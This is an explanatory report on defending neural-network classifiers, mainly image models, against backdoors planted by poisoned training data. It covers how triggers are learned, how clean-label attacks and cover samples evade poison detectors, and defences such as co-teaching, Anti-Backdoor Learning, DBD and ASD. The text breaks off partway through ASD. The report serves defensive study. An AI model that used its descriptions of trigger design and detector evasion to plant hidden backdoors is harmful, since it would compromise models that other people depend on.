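# Defending neural networks against backdoors with clean-sample selection and paired networks

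## Backdoors and what the defender has to work with

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network does what its owner expects. Training takes a lot of data and computing, so developers scrape images from the web, pay somebody else to run the training, or download a finished model, and each of these gives a stranger a chance to insert a backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built the standard example, a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a sticker on it. Its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%.

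Some defences use two networks. One network may help choose which samples the other trains on, or the two may exchange predictions, neurons or weights to repair a model that already has a backdoor. The approaches available to a defender depend mostly on what the defender has at the start. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

An image classifier consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function φ, so its output is a = φ(w·x + b). The last layer turns its sums into a probability for each class.

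Training sets the network's weights. For each labelled image, the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. It is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total loss over the training set, without checking whether the labels are correct. Fine-tuning repeats this process on an already trained network, usually with less data and for less time.

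Suppose a training set has 50,000 small photographs, with 5,000 in each of ten classes, like CIFAR-10, the benchmark used in much of this research. An attacker picks "aeroplane" as the target class and a small checkerboard square in the corner as the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attacker stamps the square on 5,000 pictures from the other nine classes and changes their labels to "aeroplane". The set still has 50,000 images, but 10,000 are now labelled "aeroplane", and half of those are pictures from other classes, such as cats and trucks, with the square in the corner.

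*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) treats training on such data as two simultaneous tasks, a clean task on the 45,000 untouched images and a backdoor task on the 5,000 poisoned ones. The backdoor task is easy because the poisoned images have almost nothing in common except the square and the label, so a few neurons can reduce the loss on all of them. These backdoor neurons respond to the square and push the output towards "aeroplane". Gu and colleagues explain that the attacker would ideally add a second small network that looks only for the trigger and overrides the main one. The attacker cannot change the architecture the user specified, so they poison the data instead, and ordinary training builds the trigger detector into that network's weights.

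Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) excludes images that already belong to the target class from the ASR, since assigning them to that class is correct even without a backdoor. With a poisoning rate of 5%, half that of the running example, and no defence, it reports a clean accuracy of 94.92% and an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10. For comparison, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports a clean accuracy of 93.65% for a similar network trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. An owner who checks accuracy on held-out images sees nothing wrong, because none of those images has a square in the corner.

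A network with a low ASR may still misclassify triggered images, for example by labelling a triggered image of a cat as a frog instead of an aeroplane. Wu and colleagues therefore also report the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly.

### Attacks that keep the labels correct

The running example is a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned samples carry false labels. Anyone who opens the "aeroplane" folder will find 5,000 pictures that do not belong there. A clean-label attack avoids this mismatch by altering only images that already belong to the target class and keeping their labels.

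Clean-label attacks are harder than they sound, because the network can recognise a clear picture of an aeroplane by its wings without relying on the square. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) addresses this by making the poisoned images hard to classify without the trigger, for instance by adding small distortions that hide the usual features from the network while a human still sees an aeroplane. The attacker can also poison only images from the target class, which limits the poisoning rate. In the running example, a 10% rate would use up every aeroplane in the set. Huang and colleagues poisoned 2.5% of the data, which was a quarter of the target class.

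Clean-label attacks also fail more often. In *SCR*, a study of a new poison filter, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) dropped three of them from their tests on benchmarks with 100 and 200 classes because the attacks' ASR did not exceed 80%.

Another refinement adds cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct label. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed them in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* to defeat filters that look for poisoned samples as a separate cluster inside the network. If the trigger is a square and every image with a square is labelled "aeroplane", the network can classify those images by the square alone, and the poisoned images end up looking alike internally. If some images of cats with squares keep the label "cat", that rule no longer fits the data, so the network must also use the rest of the picture, and the cluster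 becomes less distinct.

Cover samples weaken the backdoor during training, but Qi and colleagues recover much of the loss by using faint triggers in the training data and the full-strength trigger at the time of attack. This approach can make poisoned samples much harder to detect. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Yang and colleagues, an established detector called Beatrix caught 96.2% of the poisoned samples when the trigger was a pattern blended over the whole image, but 40.8% when the attacker adapted that attack with cover samples and weakened triggers. A filter that removed the cover samples and left the poisoned samples in place would presumably strengthen the backdoor.

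### Measuring a filter

Evaluating a filter requires both its true positive rate (TPR), the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean samples it flags by mistake. A filter can do very well on one and still be of little use. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by the original BadNets attack, Yang and colleagues found that the detector PSBD caught all 500 poisoned images but had an FPR of 11.31%, which means discarding about 5,600 clean images. Another detector, AGPD, flagged practically no clean images but missed about 146 of the 500 poisoned ones.

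Missing a poisoned image can do more harm than discarding a clean one. In the running example, a filter with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 2% discards 900 of the 45,000 clean images, which hardly matters, and lets through 50 poisoned ones, which might matter. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) also treats missed poison as the worse error, and accepts some extra false alarms to reduce it.

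In tests by Yang and colleagues, one clean-label attack on CIFAR-100 reached an ASR above 80% with 50 poisoned images in 50,000. Because 50 images equal a tenth of a class in CIFAR-100, the result does not directly apply to a dataset with ten classes of 5,000 images. Still, it shows that a TPR of 99% can leave enough poisoned images in the data to be a concern.

In the same study, Yang and colleagues deleted the flagged samples and retrained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 0.54% and clean accuracy was 94.61%, compared with 94.97% for training on unpoisoned data. When they instead deleted the same number of samples from each class at random, the ASR stayed at 93.56%, so the reduction depended on which samples were removed.

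The filter has an average false positive rate (FPR) of 1.96%, but it flags samples only in classes that look suspicious as a whole. When it singles out the attacked class, nearly all the false positives are therefore in that class. On CIFAR-10, they make up very roughly a fifth of the class's genuine images.

### A suspect dataset or a suspect model

A defender either controls the training but does not trust the dataset, or has a finished model they do not trust and a small trusted clean set, meaning samples they know to be unpoisoned. Wu and colleagues' benchmark software has one module for each case. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 defences, of which nearly 60% work on the finished model after training and 33% work during training.

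The defender with the dataset has all 50,000 images and can choose the architecture, the loss, the order of the samples and the number of networks, but cannot be certain that any given image is clean. Huang and colleagues assume that the defender has no samples known to be clean. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption, and its defender also does not know the poisoning rate, the trigger or the target class. The methods that fit this situation use one network to choose training samples for another.

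*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) sets three requirements for a backdoor defence: it should produce a model as accurate as one trained on unpoisoned data, need no clean reference set (which someone would have to vet by hand), and add little training time. The last requirement is the hardest for paired networks to meet, because there are two networks to train.

In practice, many defenders could vet a few images, and some methods require it. Yang and colleagues use 30 clean images per class, which is 300 for ten classes but 6,000 for a benchmark with 200. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) starts from a handful of clean seed samples, but it still suppressed the backdoor when one to three of them were poisoned. It also worked on CIFAR-10 with 100 seed images from a different dataset, ImageNet, keeping accuracy above 92% and ASR below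 4%. A defender with no trusted images from the suspect source may therefore be able to use trusted images from another dataset.

A defender who has only the finished model cannot filter the poisoned data, because whoever trained the model kept it. Repairing the model requires full access to its weights, which a query-only interface does not provide, and clean images to guide the repair. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, assume the defender has clean images amounting to 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images in the running example. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports effective repair with 0.1%, which would be 50 images. In this report, paired methods are those that use a second network, often a partly cleaned copy of the first, to guide the repair or supply neurons or weights for it.

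Fine-tuning on the clean images, the obvious repair, often fails to remove the backdoor. Across six attacks, Li and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning lowered the average ASR from 99% to 37%, but for two of the attacks it stayed above 70%. Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes the weights little when the backdoored model already classifies the clean images well, because there is little loss left to reduce. In one of their cases, with a 5% poisoning rate, the model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked better at a 10% rate, where the model started at 92%, because it changed the network more and weakened the backdoor.

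Repair takes much less computation than training from scratch. Li and colleagues fine-tune on 2,500 images for ten epochs, or passes through the data, so the network processes 25,000 images, counting repeats. Training from scratch on 50,000 images for 200 epochs means processing ten million, and a paired method may need twice that.

A defender who has the dataset can also train a model on all of it and then repair the model with whatever clean subset a filter has produced. A defender who has only a finished model can't filter the training set, because it can't be recovered from the model.

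### Why use a second network

A single network could sort the data by repeatedly selecting the samples that look clean and training on them, but its mistakes would reinforce themselves. *DivideMix* (2020), which presents a method for training on data with wrong labels, describes how this happens. If the network selects a mislabelled sample as clean, it trains on that sample and learns to fit the wrong label. The sample's loss then falls, so it looks more trustworthy at the next sorting. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) compare this to students marking their own exam papers, and instead have each of two networks select samples for the other.

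The swap only helps if the two networks make different mistakes. *DivideMix* keeps the networks different by using different random starting weights, sample orders and divisions of the data. This plausibly protects against careless labelling, where the errors follow no design and may well mislead each network differently. It is much less clear that this is enough against an attacker, because the square sits in the same corner for both networks. Both can learn it, and they may then agree on the same wrong samples.

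The two networks must therefore differ in some way that is relevant to the trigger. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) groups existing defences by how they assess samples. Some use a model that is kept as clean as possible, for example by training it without the labels. Others use a model that may well have the backdoor and treat its reaction to the trigger as the signal. Zhu and colleagues take the second approach to its extreme. They train one network, the Victim, on the most suspicious samples so that it becomes good at detecting poisoned ones, and they train the network they intend to keep on the samples left after the Victim filters the data.

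Two networks can exchange samples, predictions or intermediate-layer activity. Exchanging samples requires a dataset to choose them from, while predictions suit either defender. The Victim's predictions also help to suppress the target class when the other network relabels suspicious images. Li and colleagues match the activity of the two networks' intermediate layers.

The remaining option is to exchange neurons or weights between two networks. *CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues) does this with networks that share most of their weights and have separate output layers. This option requires the most access and works only where the two networks have matching parts, which is easiest to arrange when both start as copies of the same suspect model.

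## What a low training loss says about a sample

Networks that select training samples for each other usually rank them by training loss, which needs almost no extra computation. A low loss means that the network already gives a high probability to the sample's label. When annotators have made random mistakes, the samples that a network fits early mostly have correct labels, so keeping low-loss samples filters out many of the errors. But if an attacker has planted a trigger, the samples fitted early are often the poisoned ones, and the same rule may concentrate the poison in the selected data.

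### Random label errors

Suppose careless annotators give random wrong labels to a fifth of the images in CIFAR-10. The correctly labelled cats share features such as ears, fur and whiskers, so an adjustment that lowers the loss on one tends to lower it on the others. A cat labelled "truck" and a frog labelled "ship" share no such features, so the network can fit them only by memorising each image separately, which takes longer.

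A network learns the clean, easy patterns in the first epochs and fits the wrong labels later, so ordinary training on noisy data reaches a high test accuracy and then loses much of it. Han and colleagues call this the memorisation effect and built co-teaching on it. With half the labels in CIFAR-10 wrong, an ordinary network's test accuracy averaged 48.87% over the last ten of 200 epochs. Before the network fits the wrong labels, the samples that carry them have high losses, and a method that drops high-loss samples in that period can keep the network from memorising those labels.

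### How co-teaching works

Co-teaching trains two networks, f and g, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. In each epoch, the training program shuffles the dataset and splits it into mini-batches of 128 samples. It then does the following for each mini-batch:

1. It computes the loss of every sample under f, and separately under g.
2. For each network, it ranks the samples by loss and keeps a share R with the lowest losses.
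3. It updates f on the samples that g kept, and g on the samples that f kept.

A dropped sample returns in the next epoch, so no selection is final.

The kept share depends on the epoch T:

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/T_k, 1)

Here τ is the share of samples that the networks eventually drop, and T_k is the number of epochs they take to reach it. Han and colleagues set T_k to 10 and τ to the noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong. At a noise rate of 50%, each network keeps 96 of the 128 samples after five epochs and 64 after ten. The networks can safely use nearly all the samples at the start because they have not begun to memorise, but they need to drop more later, when they would otherwise start to fit the wrong labels.

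The schedule requires a noise rate, which Han and colleagues assume the user knows or can estimate from a validation set. Accuracy depends heavily on this choice. In one test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 45% of the labels were wrong. Test accuracy was 87.63% with τ at the true rate, 66.74% with τ at half the true rate, and 69.47% with τ at 1.5 times the true rate. The best result, 97.89%, came with τ at 1.25 times the true rate, so dropping some good samples along with the bad improved accuracy. A defender usually has no comparable estimate of the poisoning rate.

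The exchange in the third step is meant to slow the build-up of errors. If f wrongly keeps a mislabelled sample, g trains on that sample and f doesn't, unless g made the same mistake, so the error doesn't directly lower f's loss on the sample in the next epoch. Because g started from different weights, it has a different decision boundary and may well give the sample a high loss, in which case it doesn't pass the sample to f. Han and colleagues also expect g to weaken the error, since a network early in training resists the occasional wrong label. They offer this as an intuition and leave a theoretical guarantee to future work.

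Their experiments support this. They compared co-teaching with a version of MentorNet in which a single network selects its own low-loss samples. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomly wrong, co-teaching reached 74.02% accuracy and MentorNet 71.10%. The gap was much larger, 72.62% against 58.14%, when 45% of each class carried the label of one particular other class, as might happen if annotators confused two similar dog breeds. These errors look more like an attack than random ones do, but the mislabeled images still contain no added mark that a network could learn.

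Training two networks helps little without a good score for selecting samples. Han and colleagues also tested Decoupling, which trains two networks on the samples where their predictions differ, regardless of loss. Its accuracy was 51.49% and 48.80% in the same two settings, about the same as ordinary training. Co-teaching's gains therefore depend on low-loss samples being mostly clean.

### When the poisoned samples are the easiest to fit

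*Anti-Backdoor Learning* tested whether this holds for backdoors by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn, training a small image classifier each time, and recording the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. For all nine attacks, the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster in the first few epochs than the loss on the clean images. For six of them, the poisoned-image loss was almost zero after two epochs. Stronger attacks generally produced a faster fall, and so did higher poisoning rates in a comparison of 1%, 5% and 10%.

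The shared trigger explains this, because an adjustment that fits one image with the square helps fit all 5,000. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* argues that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that the network learns slowly weakens the attack or requires more poisoned samples. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) points out that the pattern becomes unreliable with small triggers, low poisoning rates or cover samples.

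Co-teaching could increase the share of poisoned samples in a mini-batch. Suppose that 13 of the 128 samples (10.2%) are poisoned and already have the lowest losses in both networks. The defender guesses that a tenth of the labels are wrong, so each network keeps the 115 samples with the lowest losses. This removes 13 clean samples and no poisoned ones, which raises the poisoned share to 11.3%. Exchanging samples doesn't help, because each network passes the same 13 poisoned samples to the other.

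Dropping 13 samples at random would have worked slightly better, since it would have left the poisoned share at 10.2% on average. Dropping half the mini-batch to be safe would make things worse, because the 13 poisoned samples would then make up 20.3% of the remaining 64. If the poisoned samples had had the highest losses, the original rule would have removed all of them.

There seems to be no published test of co-teaching itself against a backdoor, so the example is an inference from the selection rule of Han and colleagues, who tested only wrong labels, and the loss curves in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. The question matters in practice because researchers borrow from work on label errors. Liu's PhD thesis (2022) bases a backdoor defence on the connection between label corruption and poisoning. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) includes confident learning,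 a technique for finding wrong labels, among its tools for choosing which samples a person should inspect for dirty-label poison.

The closest published test had the opposite result. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) used one network and selected samples from the whole dataset instead of from mini-batches. Their method trains the network, keeps the fixed share of samples with the lowest losses, retrains on those from fresh weights, and repeats. It works well on ordinary label errors. When 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were systematically wrong, it raised accuracy from 62.03% to 81.01%.

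For the backdoor test, Shen and Sanghavi added 250 falsely labelled images with an X-shaped or L-shaped mark to CIFAR-10, which was 5% of the target class. Their method kept 98% of the data, dropping about 1,000 images per round. It ran four rounds with early stopping, then one full round. Across four combinations of classes and marks, the ASR fell from between 96.3% and 98.1% to between 0.1% and 1.3%, while clean accuracy stayed around 90%. The network had fitted the clean images first, so the poisoned ones had high losses and the method removed most of them. Without early stopping, the method performed poorly.

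*Anti-Backdoor Learning* comments that Shen and Sanghavi studied only simple attacks in the style of BadNets, but this can't fully explain the difference, because BadNets was also one of the nine attacks whose poisoned images the network fitted first. The poisoning rate is a more likely reason, since 250 images are 0.5% of CIFAR-10 and the rate in the other experiment was 10%. Even so, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* lowered the ASR of a BadNets attack from 99.52% to 3.01% at a rate of 1%, which suggests that its low-loss samples still included many poisoned images. The two studies also used different triggers, networks and training schedules, so they do not show where the order reverses. A defender who knows nothing about the attack cannot tell in advance whether keeping the low-loss samples will remove the poison or preserve it.

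### Isolating the lowest losses and unlearning them

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* reverses the rule and treats the samples with the lowest losses as suspect. A simple loss cutoff separates poisoned images from clean ones poorly. The loss curves are averages, so some poisoned images have high losses and a cutoff would miss them. Missing even a few can matter, because a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Many clean images also reach a low loss if training goes on for long enough. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest losses after 20 epochs were poisoned. That is better than the 10% expected by chance, but about 370 of the 500 were clean.

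The method therefore changes the loss during the first 20 epochs in order to widen the gap. If ℓ is a sample's ordinary cross-entropy loss, training minimises the average of

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

with the threshold γ set to 0.5. This is called local gradient ascent. While ℓ is above 0.5, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. Once ℓ drops below 0.5, the sign becomes negative and the next step raises the loss again. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the labelled class, so the clean images hover around that level and never become very easy.

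The formula also pushes the losses of poisoned images back up when they fall below the threshold. According to *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, these losses stay low anyway because they fall so much faster than those of clean images. The formula doesn't guarantee this, but it worked in the BadNets test. All 500 images with the lowest losses were now poisoned, and the method achieved the same 100% precision on a set of traffic signs and on a subset of ImageNet. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 gave the same precision, though 1.5 made training less stable.

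By this time, the network has already learned the backdoor. In the running example, moreover, the 500 isolated images are only a tenth of the poison. The method next trains on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy, and then spends 20 epochs minimising

(average loss on the remaining images) − (average loss on the isolated images)

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated images, which weakens the link between the square and the label "aeroplane". The other 4,500 poisoned images strengthen it, but the formula averages over each set separately. The 500 isolated images therefore have as much total weight as the remaining 49,500, of which only 9% are poisoned. The attack also relies on a single link between one trigger and one class, so a small sample of poisoned images is enough to break it.

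Deleting the 500 isolated images and retraining from scratch left the ASR at 100%, while unlearning them reduced it to 3.04%. Shuffling their labels also left the ASR at almost 100%. When the method isolated 10,000 images instead, deletion and retraining lowered the ASR to 11.21%, and shuffling the labels lowered it to 30.23%.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reduced the average ASR from 97.73% to 7.69%, compared with 20.40% for Neural Attention Distillation, the best of the three repair methods in the comparison. Its average clean accuracy was 84.76%, compared with 89.12% for ordinary training on unpoisoned data. When the data contained no poison, the defence lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. It was less effective against triggers that cover the whole image or vary from one image to the next. The ASR remained at 16.23% for a blended pattern, 18.46%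 for a trigger that changes with each image, and 29.81% for an attack that combines features of existing classes.

The defence also withstood much more poison than it isolated. When half the dataset was poisoned and only 1% was isolated, the ASR was between 5% and 27% for four attacks. At a poisoning rate of 70%, the ASR rose above 60% for two of them, though few people would want to train on such data. These results made the method a standard point of comparison, and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) uses it as one of four baseline defences.

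### Cross-entropy, reverse cross-entropy and their sum

All the losses above are cross-entropy. Some backdoor defences instead use symmetric cross-entropy, which was designed for data with wrong labels. It adds a second term that swaps the roles of the label and the prediction.

Write p(k|x) for the probability that the network gives to class k for image x. Write q(k|x) for the label in the same form, so that q is 1 for the labelled class y and 0 for every other class. Cross-entropy is

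CE = −Σₖ q(k|x) · log p(k|x) = −log p(y|x)

Only the labelled class remains, because q is 0 for the rest. Reverse cross-entropy swaps p and q:

RCE = −Σₖ p(k|x) · log q(k|x)

It treats the prediction as the truth and measures how far the label is from it. This is reasonable if labels are often wrong, since a half-trained network may be a better guide to the true class than a careless annotator. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so the calculation replaces each 0 in q with a tiny number ε. Let C = −log ε. The labelled class contributes nothing, because log 1 is 0. Every other class contributes C · p(k|x), and the probabilities of those classes add up to 1 − p(y|x). The whole sum is therefore

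RCE = C · (1 − p(y|x))

With ε = 10⁻⁵, the value that Zhao and Wressnegger use, C is about 11.5. Symmetric cross-entropy is the weighted sum

SCE = α · CE + β · RCE

and its default weights for CIFAR-10 are α = 0.1 and β = 1.

The table gives the three losses and their pulls for samples ranging from easy to hard. A loss's pull is how strongly a training step raises the labelled class's score before the softmax. It is 1 − p for cross-entropy and C · p · (1 − p) for reverse cross-entropy, where p is p(y|x).

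| p(y\|x) | CE | RCE | SCE | Pull of CE | Pull of RCE | Pull of SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (easy) | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.76 | 5.83 | 0.50 | 2.88 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10.36 | 10.59 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| 0.01 (hard) | 4.61 | 11.40 | 11.86 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

All three losses fall whenever p(y|x) rises, so they rank a given network's samples in the same order. In the illustrative mini-batch, the same 115 samples would have the lowest losses under any of them. If the network fits the poisoned samples best, switching to another of these losses therefore can't stop a selection rule from choosing them.

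The choice of loss does affect calculations that use the loss values themselves, such as averages over a class. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few very hard samples can dominate an average, whereas reverse cross-entropy always lies between 0 and C. Reverse cross-entropy also spreads easy samples further apart than cross-entropy does. When the probability of the label falls from 0.99 to 0.9, reverse cross-entropy rises by about 1 and cross-entropy by about 0.1. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the reverse term was mainly responsible for separating poisoned from clean samples, and they use it alone in HARVEY, a defence that trains a network to recognise the poison.

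Cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on the samples that the network fits worst, which is why the network eventually memorises wrong labels. Under reverse cross-entropy, the gradient is largest when the network gives the label a probability of 0.5, and it almost disappears at 0.01. If the network is already confident that an image is a cat, the label "truck" has little effect on it. The small share of cross-entropy in the symmetric version lets the network still learn something from hard but correctly labelled samples.

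This protection probably does little against a trigger, because the reverse term holds back only labels whose probability stays low. A ten-class network starts out giving each class a probability of about 0.1, where the gradient of reverse cross-entropy is about as large as that of cross-entropy. The poisoned images reinforce one another, so the probabilities of their labels soon rise into the middle range, where the gradient of reverse cross-entropy is largest.

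Text classifiers provide some indirect evidence. In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a shallow model together with a main model and computed the loss on their combined prediction. The shallow model learns the easy link between trigger and label, so the main model is less likely to learn it. Only the main model is deployed. The attacker's false labels remain in the data, so they also tried adding four techniques for handling noisy labels, including symmetric cross-entropy.

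The experiments on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, used inserted words, an inserted sentence, a particular sentence structure, and a mixture of these as triggers. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 95% in every case.

| ASR on SST-2 | Words | Sentence | Structure | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models alone | 9.98% | 18.20% | 29.06% | 28.35% |
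| With symmetric cross-entropy | 10.09% | 25.88% | 30.47% | 26.32% |
| With re-weighting | 7.02% | 15.24% | 14.69% | 19.96% |

Symmetric cross-entropy lowered the ASR only for the mixture, by two percentage points, and raised clean accuracy slightly in three of the four cases. The two-model design had already removed most of the backdoor, so the experiment does not show how symmetric cross-entropy would perform by itself. Even a model trained on clean data had an ASR of 11% to 25% because it misclassifies some sentences, so small differences in the table may mean little. Re-weighting lowered the ASR in all four cases. It gives less weight to the samples that the shallow model predicts with high confidence, which are the samples that co-teaching would keep.

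## Building a clean subset in which low loss means clean

A defender can make low loss a sign that a sample is clean again by keeping the network from linking the trigger to the target class before it ranks the samples. This is difficult because the network needs some training on labels before it can rank them, and the attacker has falsified some of those labels.

### DBD: features first, labels later

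Huang and colleagues call their method Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense (DBD). It treats a classifier as two parts. The feature extractor, which makes up most of the network, turns an image into a list of numbers called its features, and a small classifier at the end turns the features into class probabilities. Ordinary training adjusts both at once, so the extractor can develop a detector for the square while the classifier connects that detector to "aeroplane". DBD trains them separately:

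1. It removes all the labels and trains the extractor on the images alone for 100 epochs.
2. It freezes the extractor and trains the classifier on the whole labelled dataset for 10 epochs.
3. It ranks the samples by loss and keeps the labels of the lowest half.
4. It fine-tunes the whole network on the labelled half together with the other half, now unlabelled, and repeats the ranking after every epoch. On CIFAR-10 this takes 190 epochs.

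The first step uses SimCLR, a form of self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves. For each image in a mini-batch, the program makes two altered versions by random cropping, flipping, colour changes and blurring. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the features of two versions of the same image, the loss is

ℓ = −log [ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(s(zᵢ, zₖ)/t) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two feature lists, t is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other altered images in the mini-batch. This is a cross-entropy loss for the task of finding the partner of image i. It never uses a class label, so nothing ties the square to "aeroplane", and the cropping and blurring often damage the square as well. Huang and colleagues plotted the features and found that poisoned images formed a cluster of their own after ordinary training, but lay among images of their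 true class after self-supervised training.

A relabelled image then behaves like an accidental labelling error. In the running example, about 556 of the 5,000 cat pictures carry the square and the label "aeroplane". If the extractor gives them the same features as the other cats, the classifier must assign the same probabilities to all 5,000. Cross-entropy is lowest when those probabilities match the label proportions, 0.89 for "cat" and 0.11 for "aeroplane". The loss is then about 0.12 on a correctly labelled cat and 2.2 on a poisoned one. Real features are less uniform, but the poisoned images are still a minority among their neighbours. DBD trains the classifier with symmetric cross-entropy, which widened the gap between clean and poisoned losses in a test with 20% of the data poisoned.

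This explanation doesn't directly cover clean-label attacks. Huang and colleagues argue that the distortions in a label-consistent attack have a similar effect, because they make the aeroplane look like another class to the network. In practice, high loss was a weaker sign of poisoning. All of the 375 highest-loss images in the target class were poisoned under BadNets, but only 163 were under the clean-label attack, compared with about 94 expected by chance. The half of the dataset with the lowest loss was still almost free of poison. It contained 13 of the 1,250 poisoned samples in the clean-label attack, and between 6 and 38 of the 2,500 in each of three dirty-label attacks.

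The last step uses MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that trains on labelled and unlabelled samples together, to recover the information in the half that lost its labels. MixMatch guesses a label for each unlabelled image from the network's own predictions. Training then minimises the cross-entropy on the labelled images plus a weighted squared difference between prediction and guess on the unlabelled ones. If the network classifies a cat with a square as a cat, it trains on that image with the label "cat", and the attacker's image becomes an example in which the square doesn't change the label. But the same procedure could strengthen the backdoor if the network already tends to predict "aeroplane" for the image.

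Huang and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10, 30 classes of ImageNet and a set of faces. They used BadNets, a blended pattern and WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a mark. On CIFAR-10 they also used the label-consistent attack. The ASR stayed below 2% in every case. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 89.67% and 92.41%, two to five points below that of a network trained without a defence. On ImageNet it was within about a point of the undefended network's accuracy.

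The ablation, which removes or replaces parts of the method, gives the following results on CIFAR-10.

| Version | BadNets: accuracy | BadNets: ASR | Blended: accuracy | Blended: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.92% | 100% | 94.14% | 98.25% |
| DBD with an extractor trained on the labels | 93.66% | 100% | 93.47% | 99.93% |
| Label-free extractor, classifier trained with cross-entropy | 82.25% | 5.20% | 81.85% | 12.19% |
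| The same with symmetric cross-entropy | 82.34% | 5.12% | 82.30% | 6.24% |
| The same, with the classifier tuned on the kept half | 78.94% | 4.02% | 78.78% | 3.70% |
| Full DBD | 92.41% | 0.96% | 92.18% | 1.73% |

The second row keeps the low-loss selection and the semi-supervised training but lets the extractor learn from the attacker's labels. The defence then has no effect, as expected if low loss selects the poisoned samples. Label-free features remove most of the backdoor by themselves but lower accuracy by about 12 points. The final step recovers most of that accuracy, since it is the only one that adapts the extractor to the ten classes. The choice of self-supervised method or noisy-label loss matters much less. Replacing SimCLR with two other self-supervised methods kept the ASR at or below 1.3%, and two other noisy-label losses kept it at or below 1.51%.

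### ASD: a trusted start and a temporary copy

DBD has a long training stage without labels because any label could be poisoned. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* presents a method, ASD, that avoids this stage by starting from ten trusted images per class. ASD splits the training samples into a clean pool with labels and a polluted pool without them. The network trains on both pools with MixMatch throughout, and ASD redraws the pools every epoch.

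For the first 60 epochs, the clean pool grows slowly. It starts with the 100 trusted images and gains ten more per class every five epochs, chosen for the lowest symmetric cross-entropy loss in their class. The equal quotas matter because the easiest samples overall may come from a few classes, and accuracy collapsed when ASD ignored class at this stage. The network has seen almost no false labels so far, so it has little chance to learn the trigger. When the pool grew faster, many poisoned samples entered it and the defence failed, especially against WaNet and the clean-label attack.

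From epoch 60 to 90, the clean pool is the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class. A per-class quota would be harmful here because it would require a fixed number of samples labelled "aeroplane", even if the aeroplane samples with the next-lowest loss were poisoned. When ASD kept the quotas in this stage, it failed against BadNets at a poisoning rate of 20%.

This loss-guided split leaves out clean images that are hard to classify, such as a cat seen from an odd angle. Their losses are as high as those of the poisoned images, so no loss cutoff can separate the two groups. In tests with three of the four attacks at a 20% poisoning rate, accuracy stays at only about 80% if training relies on this split to the end.

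For the last 30 epochs, ASD therefore uses a second network. In each epoch, it makes a temporary copy of the current model and trains it for one epoch on the whole dataset, with all the labels, including the attacker's. It then computes, for every sample,

drop = (loss under the model) − (loss under the copy)

and puts the half with the smallest drops into the clean pool. The copy takes no further part, and the model goes on training from the weights it had before.

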